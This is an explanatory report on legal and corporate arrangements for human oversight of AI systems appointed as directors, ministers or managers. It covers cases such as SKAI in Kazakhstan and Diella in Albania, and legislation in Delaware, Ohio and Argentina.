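# Human oversight of AI systems that hold formal roles in organisations

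## What it means for an AI system to hold an office

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan appointed SKAI, an AI system, as a voting member of the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Kazakhstan's financial regulator maintains that the appointment breaks national law, but *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reported in November 2026 that SKAI was still on the board as a pilot.

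An AI office-holder is an AI system that an organisation has given a formal role with decision-making power, such as director, manager or minister, whether or not the law recognises the appointment. SKAI is one example. Human oversight of an AI office-holder means the arrangements through which people can stop or correct its decisions, or remove it from the role. Most of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from company law, which has long dealt with the related problem of how owners keep control of the people who act for them.

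### Four kinds of role

News about AI in boardrooms tends to confuse four arrangements: a tool that advises directors, an observer that attends meetings without a vote, a board member that votes, and a manager that runs a whole business alone. They differ much more in the rights the system has than in what the software can do.

Advising is by far the most common use. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. Mertens (2023), in Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots*, sorts such tools by how close they come to making the decision. In "assisted" use the software handles administrative work, and in "augmented" use its output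 informs the directors' judgement but it has no decision rights. The directors make the decision in both cases, so a recommendation they ignore has no effect.

An observer may attend meetings and speak but cannot vote. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm named VITAL to its board, supposedly with a right to vote on investments, and VITAL became widely known as the world's first robot director. Hong Kong company law did not recognise it as a director, so the firm treated it, according to Mertens, as a board member with "observer status". Some people in the business would give an AI system no more than that status. Pippa Begg, who runs the board-software firm Board Intelligence, can imagine an AI system that interrupts a meeting to disagree, but she told Birchall that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

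A voting member takes part in the decision but rarely settles it alone, since boards usually act by majority and a single vote changes the outcome only when the others are closely divided. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent on the same period a year earlier, according to the government's own account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The agent at Lloyds could presumably have produced that figure too, but SKAI also voted on every item, as one of the eight members listed in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*.

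No American state has a company form designed for an AI system as sole manager, with no colleagues to outvote it, but Delaware has drafted one. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would manage the company's affairs and conduct its business. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them, towards predetermined goals, "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company had no manager, the owner would have to run it and designate a new AI agent within 30 days.

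### Who does what in a company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business, the directors govern it and the officers run it from day to day. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major decisions. The structure is simpler when there is only one shareholder. Kazakhstan's government is the only shareholder of the fund Samruk-Kazyna. The government can appoint members of the fund's board and end their powers early, according to HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the fund's railway subsidiary.

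Directors act together, as a board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the founding certificate provides otherwise. The law also requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than an entity such as another company. Officers are the chief executive, the chief financial officer and others whose posts the bylaws or the board define. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, the board hires and fires the executive officers. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's.

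Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with loyalty and care for another's benefit. Loyalty forbids directors from using their position for private gain. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith, Delaware's courts will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly. Shareholders who only think their directors unwise therefore have to rely on their votes, which is why the power to remove a director matters so much.

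A limited liability company, or LLC, has a looser structure. Its owners, whom the law calls members, can run the business themselves or hand it to managers, and they are not automatically liable for its debts. A lawyer likened the proposed AIC to an LLC on this point in Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet. The AIC also uses the LLC's terms. Its member is the single owner, either an individual or a Delaware entity such as a corporation, and its manager is the AI agent, with no board between them.

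### What an office adds to a task

An AI system can do much of a company's work without holding an office. Mertens notes that investment firms have handed much of their share and bond trading to algorithms, but nobody calls those algorithms directors.

An office most obviously adds a standing power to bind others. A surveyor hired to value a factory delivers a figure and leaves. Someone with the power to sell the company's factories can commit the company by signing a contract, which affects its workers and lenders, and can sell another factory next year without new permission. The Delaware General Assembly draft makes the AI manager "an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense, meaning someone whose acts count as the acts of another. An "AI agent" in the computing sense, software that acts by itself, need not be an agent in law.

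An office-holder has a duty to use the power of the office for someone else's benefit, including in situations that their instructions don't cover. The Delaware draft places fiduciary duties of loyalty and care on the AIC's member, while the AI manager must follow the company's operating agreement and keep a signed record of each of its actions.

An office is also part of a chain of accountability. Officers answer to the board and the board answers to the shareholders, and at each link somebody can demand an explanation and dismiss the person who gives a poor one. An AI system is hard to fit into that chain. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall. One remedy is to name a human who is accountable for what the AI office-holder does.

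### Approval, review, revocation and removal

People can control an office-holder in four main ways, and a human example shows how they differ. Suppose a managing director, a director who also runs the company day to day, wants to sell one of its factories.

Approval is the human consent a decision needs before it can take effect. A managing director may find a buyer for a factory and negotiate a price, but cannot complete the sale until the board agrees. The sale may even be a reserved matter, which the organisation's rules leave to a higher body. In Delaware, a board needs shareholders' approval to sell all or substantially all of a corporation's assets, so the board's consent is not enough if the factory is nearly everything the company owns.

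Review means that a human examines a decision after someone has made it and can correct it. Here the managing director signs first, and the board looks at the sale at its next meeting. If the directors think the price is too low, they may be able to cancel under the contract or negotiate a better deal. Review works best when a decision can still be reversed. A factory sale can be reversed only for a short time, because there may be little left to correct once the buyer has paid and taken possession.

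Revocation withdraws some or all of an office-holder's powers but leaves them in the role. For example, the board could end the managing director's power to sell property but let them go on hiring staff and signing supply contracts. The company would have to tell banks and likely buyers about the change, because an outsider who reasonably relied on the old power may be able to hold the company to a deal.

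Removal ends an office-holder's tenure, and the duties of the office pass to someone or something else. Removing a managing director can take two separate acts, because the board can dismiss its chief executive but, in Delaware, cannot expel a fellow director. A successor then decides what to do about the factory. Neither removal nor revocation by itself undoes a sale that the old managing director has already signed.

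Of the four, only approval applies to every decision before it takes effect. It is therefore the safest for an irreversible sale, but it takes the most work for routine business because someone has to read and consent to each item. Companies usually combine the four. For example, a managing director buys supplies freely, reports on larger contracts afterwards, asks before selling a factory, and can lose the job over any of these.

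### How shareholders remove a human director

The rules for removing human directors are the baseline for judging any arrangement for removing an AI system. Delaware and the United Kingdom both let shareholders remove a director by simple majority, but they differ in how they count the majority and how they treat the director. The table compares section 141(k) of the Delaware Code with sections 168 and 169 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*.

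| | Delaware, section 141(k) | United Kingdom, sections 168 and 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Shareholders entitled to vote at an election of directors | Shareholders, at a meeting |
| Majority | More than half of all shares entitled to vote | Ordinary resolution: more than half of the votes |
| Notice | No period in the section itself | Special notice to the company, at least 28 days before the meeting |
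| Need for a reason | None, with exceptions | None |
| Director's right to be heard | None in the section itself | Yes, at the meeting and in writing |

Because Delaware counts all the shares that could vote, a shareholder who doesn't vote in effect supports the director. The exceptions there also favour incumbents. If a corporation divides its board into classes whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, meaning some serious fault, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a corporation uses cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate, a minority with enough votes to have elected a director can block that director's removal without cause, unless shareholders remove the whole board at once.

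Delaware's courts have protected stockholders' power to remove directors. In 2017 the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw at Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, that required more than a simple majority to remove directors, a ruling summarised in the law firm RLF's *Frechter v. Zier*. Directors also cannot remove other directors. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the same court restated that rule and rejected a bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

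Britain's *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders vote to remove a director despite any agreement between the company and the director, but they must follow a set procedure. The law firm RWK Goodman (2018) warns that departing from it will probably make the resolution invalid. A shareholder must first give the company special notice that complies with section 312 of the Act (Simply-Docs, *Special Notice to Remove a Director*), which requires at least 28 days' notice before the meeting. The company must send the director a copy at once. The director may speak at the meeting and may ask the company to circulate a written defence of reasonable length to the shareholders. According to the Act's official explanatory note, the vote has to take place at a meeting because the director has this right to be heard. A director who is removed keeps any claim to compensation, so the company may have to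 pay.

### What is in dispute

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. *Smart Companies* (Kindylidi, 2020) describes a scenario in which a board keeps the final decision but follows the AI system's suggestion, either because it trusts the system or because the matter requires analysing a lot of data quickly. In this scenario the board has formal authority and the AI system has real authority.

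People take four positions on whether and how an AI system may hold office. Some hold that only humans may. Others would accept an AI office-holder if a named human answers for it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, would let AI systems run companies under state supervision. Others take a more technical approach and would control the system through its permissions, which limit what its software and accounts allow it to do. They disagree about whether rules made for human directors fit AI systems, how well these systems run a business, whether human approval and review affect outcomes, and whether anyone can remove an AI office-holder in practice.

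## The view that only humans may hold office

On this view, an office exists so that somebody has to answer for what its holder does. A director who sells a factory for half its value may lose the job and face a lawsuit from the company, and other boards will hear about it. One who lies to investors about the sale may go to prison. An AI system has no money or liberty of its own to lose, and it does not feel shame. Proponents conclude that it should not hold office.

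### The case for human office-holders

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's House of Representatives, worries about people blaming software for their own wrongdoing. He wants courts to be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. When his bill to ban AI personhood had its first hearing, Signal Ohio quoted him as saying, "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court." Pope Leo XIV similarly warned in October 2026 that legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility.

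AI companies have already given Claggett some reason to worry. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) describe how Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, were protected speech. Yet when Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Making an AI system a director would give a company one more thing to blame. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, warned Delaware's governor in a letter that the state's draft bill could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, as reported in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

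The argument about punishment became public in June 2026, when President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could own and operate entirely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that this would leave no human to hold accountable, and that prison, the ultimate deterrent for an executive, means nothing to a machine. Milei answered that personhood would make these corporations easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026) recounts the exchange.

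Milei is right that a state can stop a machine, but it is less clear that the threat of being stopped would make the machine behave well beforehand. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which argues against bans, concedes that fines work on ordinary companies because the people inside them fear lawsuits, prison or angry shareholders. It also suggests that an AI agent with its own goals might obey the law if breaking it meant losing money or computing power, but it calls the overall effect unclear. For now, Harari has the stronger argument on deterrence.

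Some supporters also give a religious reason. Claggett invokes *imago Dei*, the doctrine that humans alone bear God's image, and State Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee distinguishes AI from "God-created life" in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The argument from accountability does not depend on religion, since a conscious machine with no assets would be as hard to sue as an unconscious one.

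In *The rise of AI board members*, written for the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) say that fiduciary duties rest exclusively with human directors and that AI cannot displace those directors' accountability. They base this mostly on current law, which they accept may change, and they think formal appointments of AI systems are becoming more plausible.

### What the law requires of a director

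Company statutes differ in how many directors must be human. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be human. Section 76(3) of Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity on the management board, which runs the company. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act requires at least one director to be a natural person, so a British company with five directors could have companies as the other four.

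A company cannot fill its board seats with AI systems, even where the law allows directors who aren't human, because such a director must still be a legal person and an AI system is not one. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, concludes that the appointment of a robot is void in countries such as Germany and Switzerland, which require human directors, and also in France and England, where companies may sit on boards.

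In theory, someone could get round this by putting an AI system in charge of a company and having that company appointed as a director. Veys calls this the "technique of incorporation" in *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems* and finds that Belgian law would still require the company to name a human as its permanent representative. In Britain, four corporate directors could in principle outvote the one compulsory human director, although each of the four, if British, would need a human director of its own.

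An appointment of doubtful legality can also carry on in practice, as SKAI's has in Kazakhstan.

### Advice and judgement

Directors often take advice from experts such as valuers and lawyers, and the law encourages them to. Section 141(e) of Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. Bana and Julka report that some scholars would treat the output of an AI system in the same way. They add that directors cannot escape a claim of negligence by relying blindly on a machine's recommendation.

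Directors may not go further and hand the decision itself to software, because the people with fiduciary duties would then no longer decide anything, and the software would have no duties to anyone.

The rule still allows a board to delegate ordinary work. Under Swiss and German law, Jung explains, a board can and must delegate some day-to-day business, but it must itself set the company's strategy, decide the main features of its organisation and monitor its managers. In a takeover, for example, an AI system may go through thousands of the target's documents, but a human must decide whether to buy. Software may keep the minutes of a Swiss board meeting if the president signs them in person.

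Directors can also be personally liable for a task they were free to automate. Jung imagines a Swiss board that introduces a human-resources tool, which then fails to pay the employees' private health insurance contributions. An employee whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment may claim compensation from the responsible directors, but has to prove damage and fault. The fault might be choosing a poor tool or failing to monitor it.

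According to Bana and Julka, a board can use an AI system whose reasoning is not fully explainable, as long as the directors oversee how the company selects and validates the system and can challenge what it produces.

The distinction between advice and judgement may become harder to maintain as the advice improves. Jung thinks that directors will have a duty to use AI if it becomes part of the state of the art in management, and Veys expects boards to find it increasingly hard to justify not using it. A director who wrongly overruled a system with a good record would then have to justify that decision. The duty of care would therefore give directors a reason to follow the software, even though the rule against delegation would still require them to decide for themselves.

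### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Claggett introduced in September 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would cover the kind of AI manager described in Delaware's draft. However, the bill sets no fine for the appointment and has no rule about contracts that a wrongly appointed AI manager has already signed.

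The bill would also prevent an AI system from owning property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything it generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. An AI system would therefore have nothing to pay damages with, and the bill would void any attempt to hold it liable. The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused. Developers and manufacturers could be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not merely because someone misused their product. Owners would have to supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and labelling it "aligned" would not excuse them.

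Claggett presents all this as making humans liable, but the bill's text allows an "owner" to be a corporation. If that corporation has no money, an injured person who wants to sue its parent company must first prove one of the three things that Strohacker (2025) sets out for the state legislature in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The person must show that somebody deliberately underfunded the company to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent controlled the decisions about the AI system while using layers of companies to shield itself. Any of these would be hard for an outsider to prove.

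TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposes the bill and told legislators that its definition of AI could cover any rules-based software. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who thinks the bill commendable, also criticised the definition, pointing out that it would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. This breadth matters a great deal for the liability clauses, which would apply to every program within the definition. It has little effect on the ban on appointments, because nobody would appoint such simple programs. Route Fifty reports that Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

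The bill has since stalled in committee. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. A year later, eight AI bills, including the one to prevent AI marriage, were waiting in the Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports him saying that none of them was ready for a vote. Legislators have until mid-December 2026 to act, so House Bill 469 will probably lapse.

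### Bills and laws in other states

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, by AI Frontiers' count, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted one. Tennessee's law, the newest, dates from April 2026. It excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification*.

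These four laws do less about office-holding than their supporters might suppose. Tennessee's sponsors cited companies with AI "CEOs" as a reason for their bill. But a law which denies that an AI system is a person does not by itself forbid a company to be run by one, and AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws leave that question open. (Some lawyers think that existing LLC statutes already allow it.)

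The bills from Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would explicitly ban AI systems from holding corporate office, but none had become law by September 2026. Missouri's came closest to passing. The House Committee on Emerging Issues voted 10 to 0 for a bill with nearly the same ban as Ohio's, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The state Senate passed its own AI bill on 6 May, but the same House committee voted it down six days later, the Jefferson County Leader reported. The Senate bill also regulated political advertising and health care, so the vote may have had little to do with AI directors.

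Elsewhere, proposals concern personhood. Oklahoma's House passed one such bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

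Many of these bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the science is unsettled and that none of the bills it examined had an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It recommends a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for human directors, because legislators can keep AI systems off corporate boards without taking a view on machine consciousness. Delaware has done so by requiring directors to be natural persons.

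### Titles and real decisions

The main objection to a ban is that software can make an organisation's decisions without holding office. If a board always votes as its software recommends, it keeps only its formal authority, but a court has no appointment to declare void. Directors may well be tempted to vote this way. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74 per cent of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends.

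One draft of Missouri's legislation, the Senate committee text, would have banned AI directors and also stopped companies from authorising an AI system to make final decisions that require fiduciary judgement, such as approving a major transaction. This would apply to a company that lets software sell factories unaided, but not to one whose board always agrees with its software, because that board still makes the final decision itself. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call for natural persons to have control over AI systems and for the systems' decisions to be readable by humans in court. A readable record would at least let a judge compare the software's recommendations with the board's votes.

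British law has two doctrines for people who run a company without the title of director. A de facto director acts as a director although the company has never validly appointed them. A shadow director, under section 251 of the Companies Act, is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. An AI system can't be either, because it isn't a person in law, but whoever configures and runs it might be.

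If a controlling investor supplies the board's AI system, sets its objectives and expects the directors to follow its recommendations, a court could plausibly treat the investor as a shadow director, because the investor's instructions reach the board through the software. It would be harder to treat a vendor that sells the same software to 500 boards this way, because the vendor gives no instructions about any particular company and the Act makes an exception for people who merely give the directors professional advice. If the company runs the system itself, there is no outside operator to hold responsible, and responsibility falls to the company's own board.

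The de facto director doctrine also has a gap. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered a man who directed a company that was the sole director of 42 others. It held, by three votes to two, that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because he had acted only as a director of the first company. An operator who placed an AI-run company on a board might try the same defence. Veys considers treating the AI system itself as the de facto director in Belgium. Veys also recommends compulsory insurance, because a judgment against a system with no assets would otherwise be worth little.

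Supporters of a ban can concede that human directors may follow their software closely and still reply that a ban guarantees there is a human to sue. Shareholders know who the directors are, and a court can order the directors to pay damages. Directors who know this have a reason to read the software's recommendation before they vote for it.

The reply is strong where the law requires every director to be human, as in Delaware and Germany. It is weaker in Britain, where the one required human director could be someone with no money who signs documents without checking them. It is weaker still under the liability clauses of Ohio's bill, which a company with no assets could satisfy. Even a solvent human director may have a good defence. AI Frontiers points out that when an AI agent causes harm independently, it may be hard to show that any particular person was negligent. Directors who chose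 a reputable system, tested it and monitored it may have done nothing wrong, in which case the injured party can sue them but will lose.

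## The view that an AI system may hold office if a named human answers for it

Some people accept that somebody must answer for an office but don't think it must be the office-holder. They would let an organisation put an AI system on its board, or even in its cabinet, as long as the organisation names an accountable person, a human who answers for what the system does.

If a named human answers for the system, the organisation gains the system's analysis and still has someone whom shareholders or voters can question and dismiss. Samruk-Kazyna, for example, has given its AI system, SKAI, the board's documents going back to 2008, probably more than most new directors will ever read. If SKAI voted for a bad sale, the named human would have to explain why it did so and what they had done to check it.

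A board could get the same analysis from a tool that only advises it, so supporters also need a reason to give the system an office. The best reason is probably openness, because directors can blindly follow a private recommendation without anyone outside the boardroom knowing, whereas a vote goes into the minutes. A shareholder with access to the minutes could see that the directors had overruled the system on a large acquisition, or that they had never disagreed with it in three years.

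### SKAI in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government put SKAI on the board of the Samruk-Kazyna fund on 26 September 2025. A week later the fund presented it to the country's president as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The system uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

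Formally, SKAI can vote on large matters. Under the law on the fund, the board decides, for example, whether to buy or sell 10 per cent or more of another company, and sets the terms of larger bond issues. In 2025 the board met 21 times and considered 79 matters.

It is unclear what SKAI's vote counts for, because official descriptions of its role differ. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that a notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange called SKAI an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's list of directors has four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a "member". The draft listing document that the fund's railway subsidiary prepared for Hong Kong (HKEXnews) describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", meant to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The document gives no voting rule for this role.

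"Additional" could mean that SKAI is an extra director with an ordinary vote. Fergana News read it this way, reporting that SKAI would decide on equal terms with the other members, though it also asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The board has seven human members, so an ordinary vote would let SKAI turn a four-to-three majority into a tie. The word could also mean that the board hears SKAI's view but doesn't count it as a vote, which would make SKAI closer to an observer. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account of SKAI's first meeting mentions its voting rights and the procurement figures it presented, but records no vote.

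SKAI would be an odd independent director. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the company's management, but SKAI was trained on the fund's own papers and runs on a portfolio company's hardware. Whoever maintains it could presumably change how it votes.

The appointment also puts the board's decisions at some legal risk. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, cites article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, which allows only a natural person to be a director. When an association of minority shareholders objected, the fund pointed to the special law that governs it, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov answers that this rule only settles who elects the directors. The special law has no rule on who is eligible, and it applies ordinary company law wherever it has no rule of its own.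 The fund's reading would also let one company sit on another's board, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not permit.

Even if the appointment were valid, the board might breach the rules on procedure. A director may not delegate the work, but SKAI needs people to upload its papers and configure its part in a meeting. When the board votes by post, somebody has to sign SKAI's ballot. A court could regard any of this as delegation. A postal vote is also valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to make a quorum, and nobody has settled whether SKAI's ballot counts towards it.

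Article 58 of the same law lets a director challenge a board decision that broke the law or the company's charter if the director missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can challenge such a decision if it harmed the company's interests or their own. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so the most likely challenger is a dissenting director. A court would have less reason to overturn a decision that had enough human votes to pass without SKAI's. Still, the sums are large, and Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund's group to obtain a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

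The fund does not name anyone who answers for SKAI's votes in either its announcement or its list of directors. The government is presumably responsible, since its prime minister chairs the board and it can end SKAI's term early. Directors serve for up to three years, and the fund considers the board's performance reviews when deciding whether to end a term early. For 2024 the board reviewed itself by questionnaire, and this method would need some adapting to cover an AI system.

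### Diella in Albania

In September 2025 a presidential decree made Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for creating and running a virtual AI minister, and the government appointed a system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The national information agency, AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models.

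Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% free of corruption", and the government plans to transfer procurement to it in stages. There is no public sign that it has decided a tender yet. By mid-2025, before it became a minister, it had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, although the portal's existing software produced them. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament.

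The decree makes Rama responsible, so he could presumably also end Diella's role, and parliament could end it by voting out his government. Parliament has not used its chance to question him about the role. When Rama played a video of Diella addressing the chamber on 18 September, opposition members protested, and the session closed after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new cabinet. Gazment Bardhi, who led the main opposition party's group, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for government theft.

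Bardhi's complaint shows a problem with naming the prime minister. The anti-corruption argument for Diella depends on keeping politicians away from tenders, but a politician must be able to inspect and correct the system's work to answer for it properly. The more control Rama has over the scoring, the less reason losing bidders have to trust it, but without any control he can tell parliament only that the software decided. An independent procurement official might be a better choice, because they could open the file on a tender and correct a wrong score, and would have no allies among the bidders to protect.

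### Two observers

Systems without a vote raise fewer of these problems. In 2024 International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer's seat for Aiden Insight, a system developed by the local technology company G42. According to Ospanov, it follows discussions live and offers data, analysis and proposals. It makes no decisions, the human directors answer for how they use its suggestions, and the company can presumably abolish the seat.

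VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures' algorithm, was also only an observer. But Aralova (2020) notes in *Appointing Artificial Intelligence as a Director of a Company* that the firm's directors agreed not to make any investment VITAL had not corroborated. VITAL could therefore in effect block an investment, which an ordinary director cannot do because the other directors can outvote them. The directors had made this agreement themselves and could drop it at any time, so they remained answerable for the firm's choices. But a rule that required an accountable person only for AI systems with a formal vote would not have covered VITAL.

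### Argentina's automated companies

According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), President Milei proposed "non-human corporations" in a Financial Times article on 3 June 2026. The article, titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

The bill is more cautious than the article. Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Such a company must state this in its articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. According to Inc. Russia, Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, gives cashierless shops as an example of automation that already exists.

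An automated company would still need an administrator, the Argentine equivalent of a director. Under article 88, the shareholders appoint one or more human or legal persons as administrators, and the post is personal and cannot be delegated. If the administrator is another company, article 92 requires it to designate a single human to carry out the role permanently, and makes the company jointly liable for what that human does. Britain still lacks such a requirement, so a company can sit on a board there without naming a particular human.

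The AI system holds no office under the draft. Article 102 lets administrators use AI for operational work and decisions, but they stay liable and must configure the system and supervise its results. If the system causes harm, the company pays from its own assets, and an administrator pays only if they were at fault. The administrators can stop using the system, and the shareholders can normally remove an administrator at any time without giving a reason.

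Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the bill differently. They concluded that the version sent to the Senate would let AI agents sit on boards in place of humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The May draft does not support that reading, and The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* also reports that the bill requires a human administrator. Even so, in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced changes that would more explicitly require automated companies to have identifiable humans responsible for them. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies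 and has "human responsibility" in its title.

Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the office that registers and inspects companies in Buenos Aires, is unconvinced by the reform, including its promise of human responsibility. He told a Senate committee when it resumed its debate in August that the bill's main purpose was for business owners to answer for nothing, according to La Nación's *Senado*. By late September the bill had stalled. The inspection office had by then put other parts of the reform into effect by resolution, such as letting a company use an electronic address as its registered office, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). The bill was still in the Senate in early October. Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* does not mention it among the measures from the Senate's last ordinary session, in late November, so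 it will probably have to wait for an extraordinary session or for 2027.

The lack of anyone to imprison was not Harari's only objection to Milei. *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) summarises his column "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", in which he opposed recognising corporations under non-human control. La Nación (2026) quotes him as comparing legal personhood to a general-purpose key, which would also let AI agents into financial, economic and political systems.

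Having a human administrator partly answers the point about prison, but the point about the key is harder to answer. The bill would make the company a legal person and give the AI agent no legal status. But an agent that runs a company can use the company's bank account and sign contracts in the company's name, so it hardly needs a key of its own. The administrator would be the main person inside the company able to notice what the agent was doing, so the value of the safeguard depends on how well that person can supervise. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, called Argentina's plan bold but told reporters that removing humans from management altogether would be too risky at this stage, according to Inc. Russia.

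### Blame without control

Suppose an automated company's AI system sells a factory for half its value. The administrator had read a sensible-looking summary but could not have reconstructed the valuation behind it, even with plenty of time. The buyer has since resold the factory, and the shareholders want someone held responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had a few minutes to work out a confusing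 situation. They received much of the public blame for the crash.

The Argentine draft could produce this result or its opposite, depending on the judge. A strict judge might hold that an administrator with a duty to supervise the system's results should have caught the bad sale, and make them pay for an error hardly anyone could have found. A lenient judge might decide that the administrator had made the reasonable effort article 101 requires and owed nothing. Any creditors the sale had cheated could then claim only against the company's assets, and the draft's general rules let shareholders set its capital at any figure they choose.

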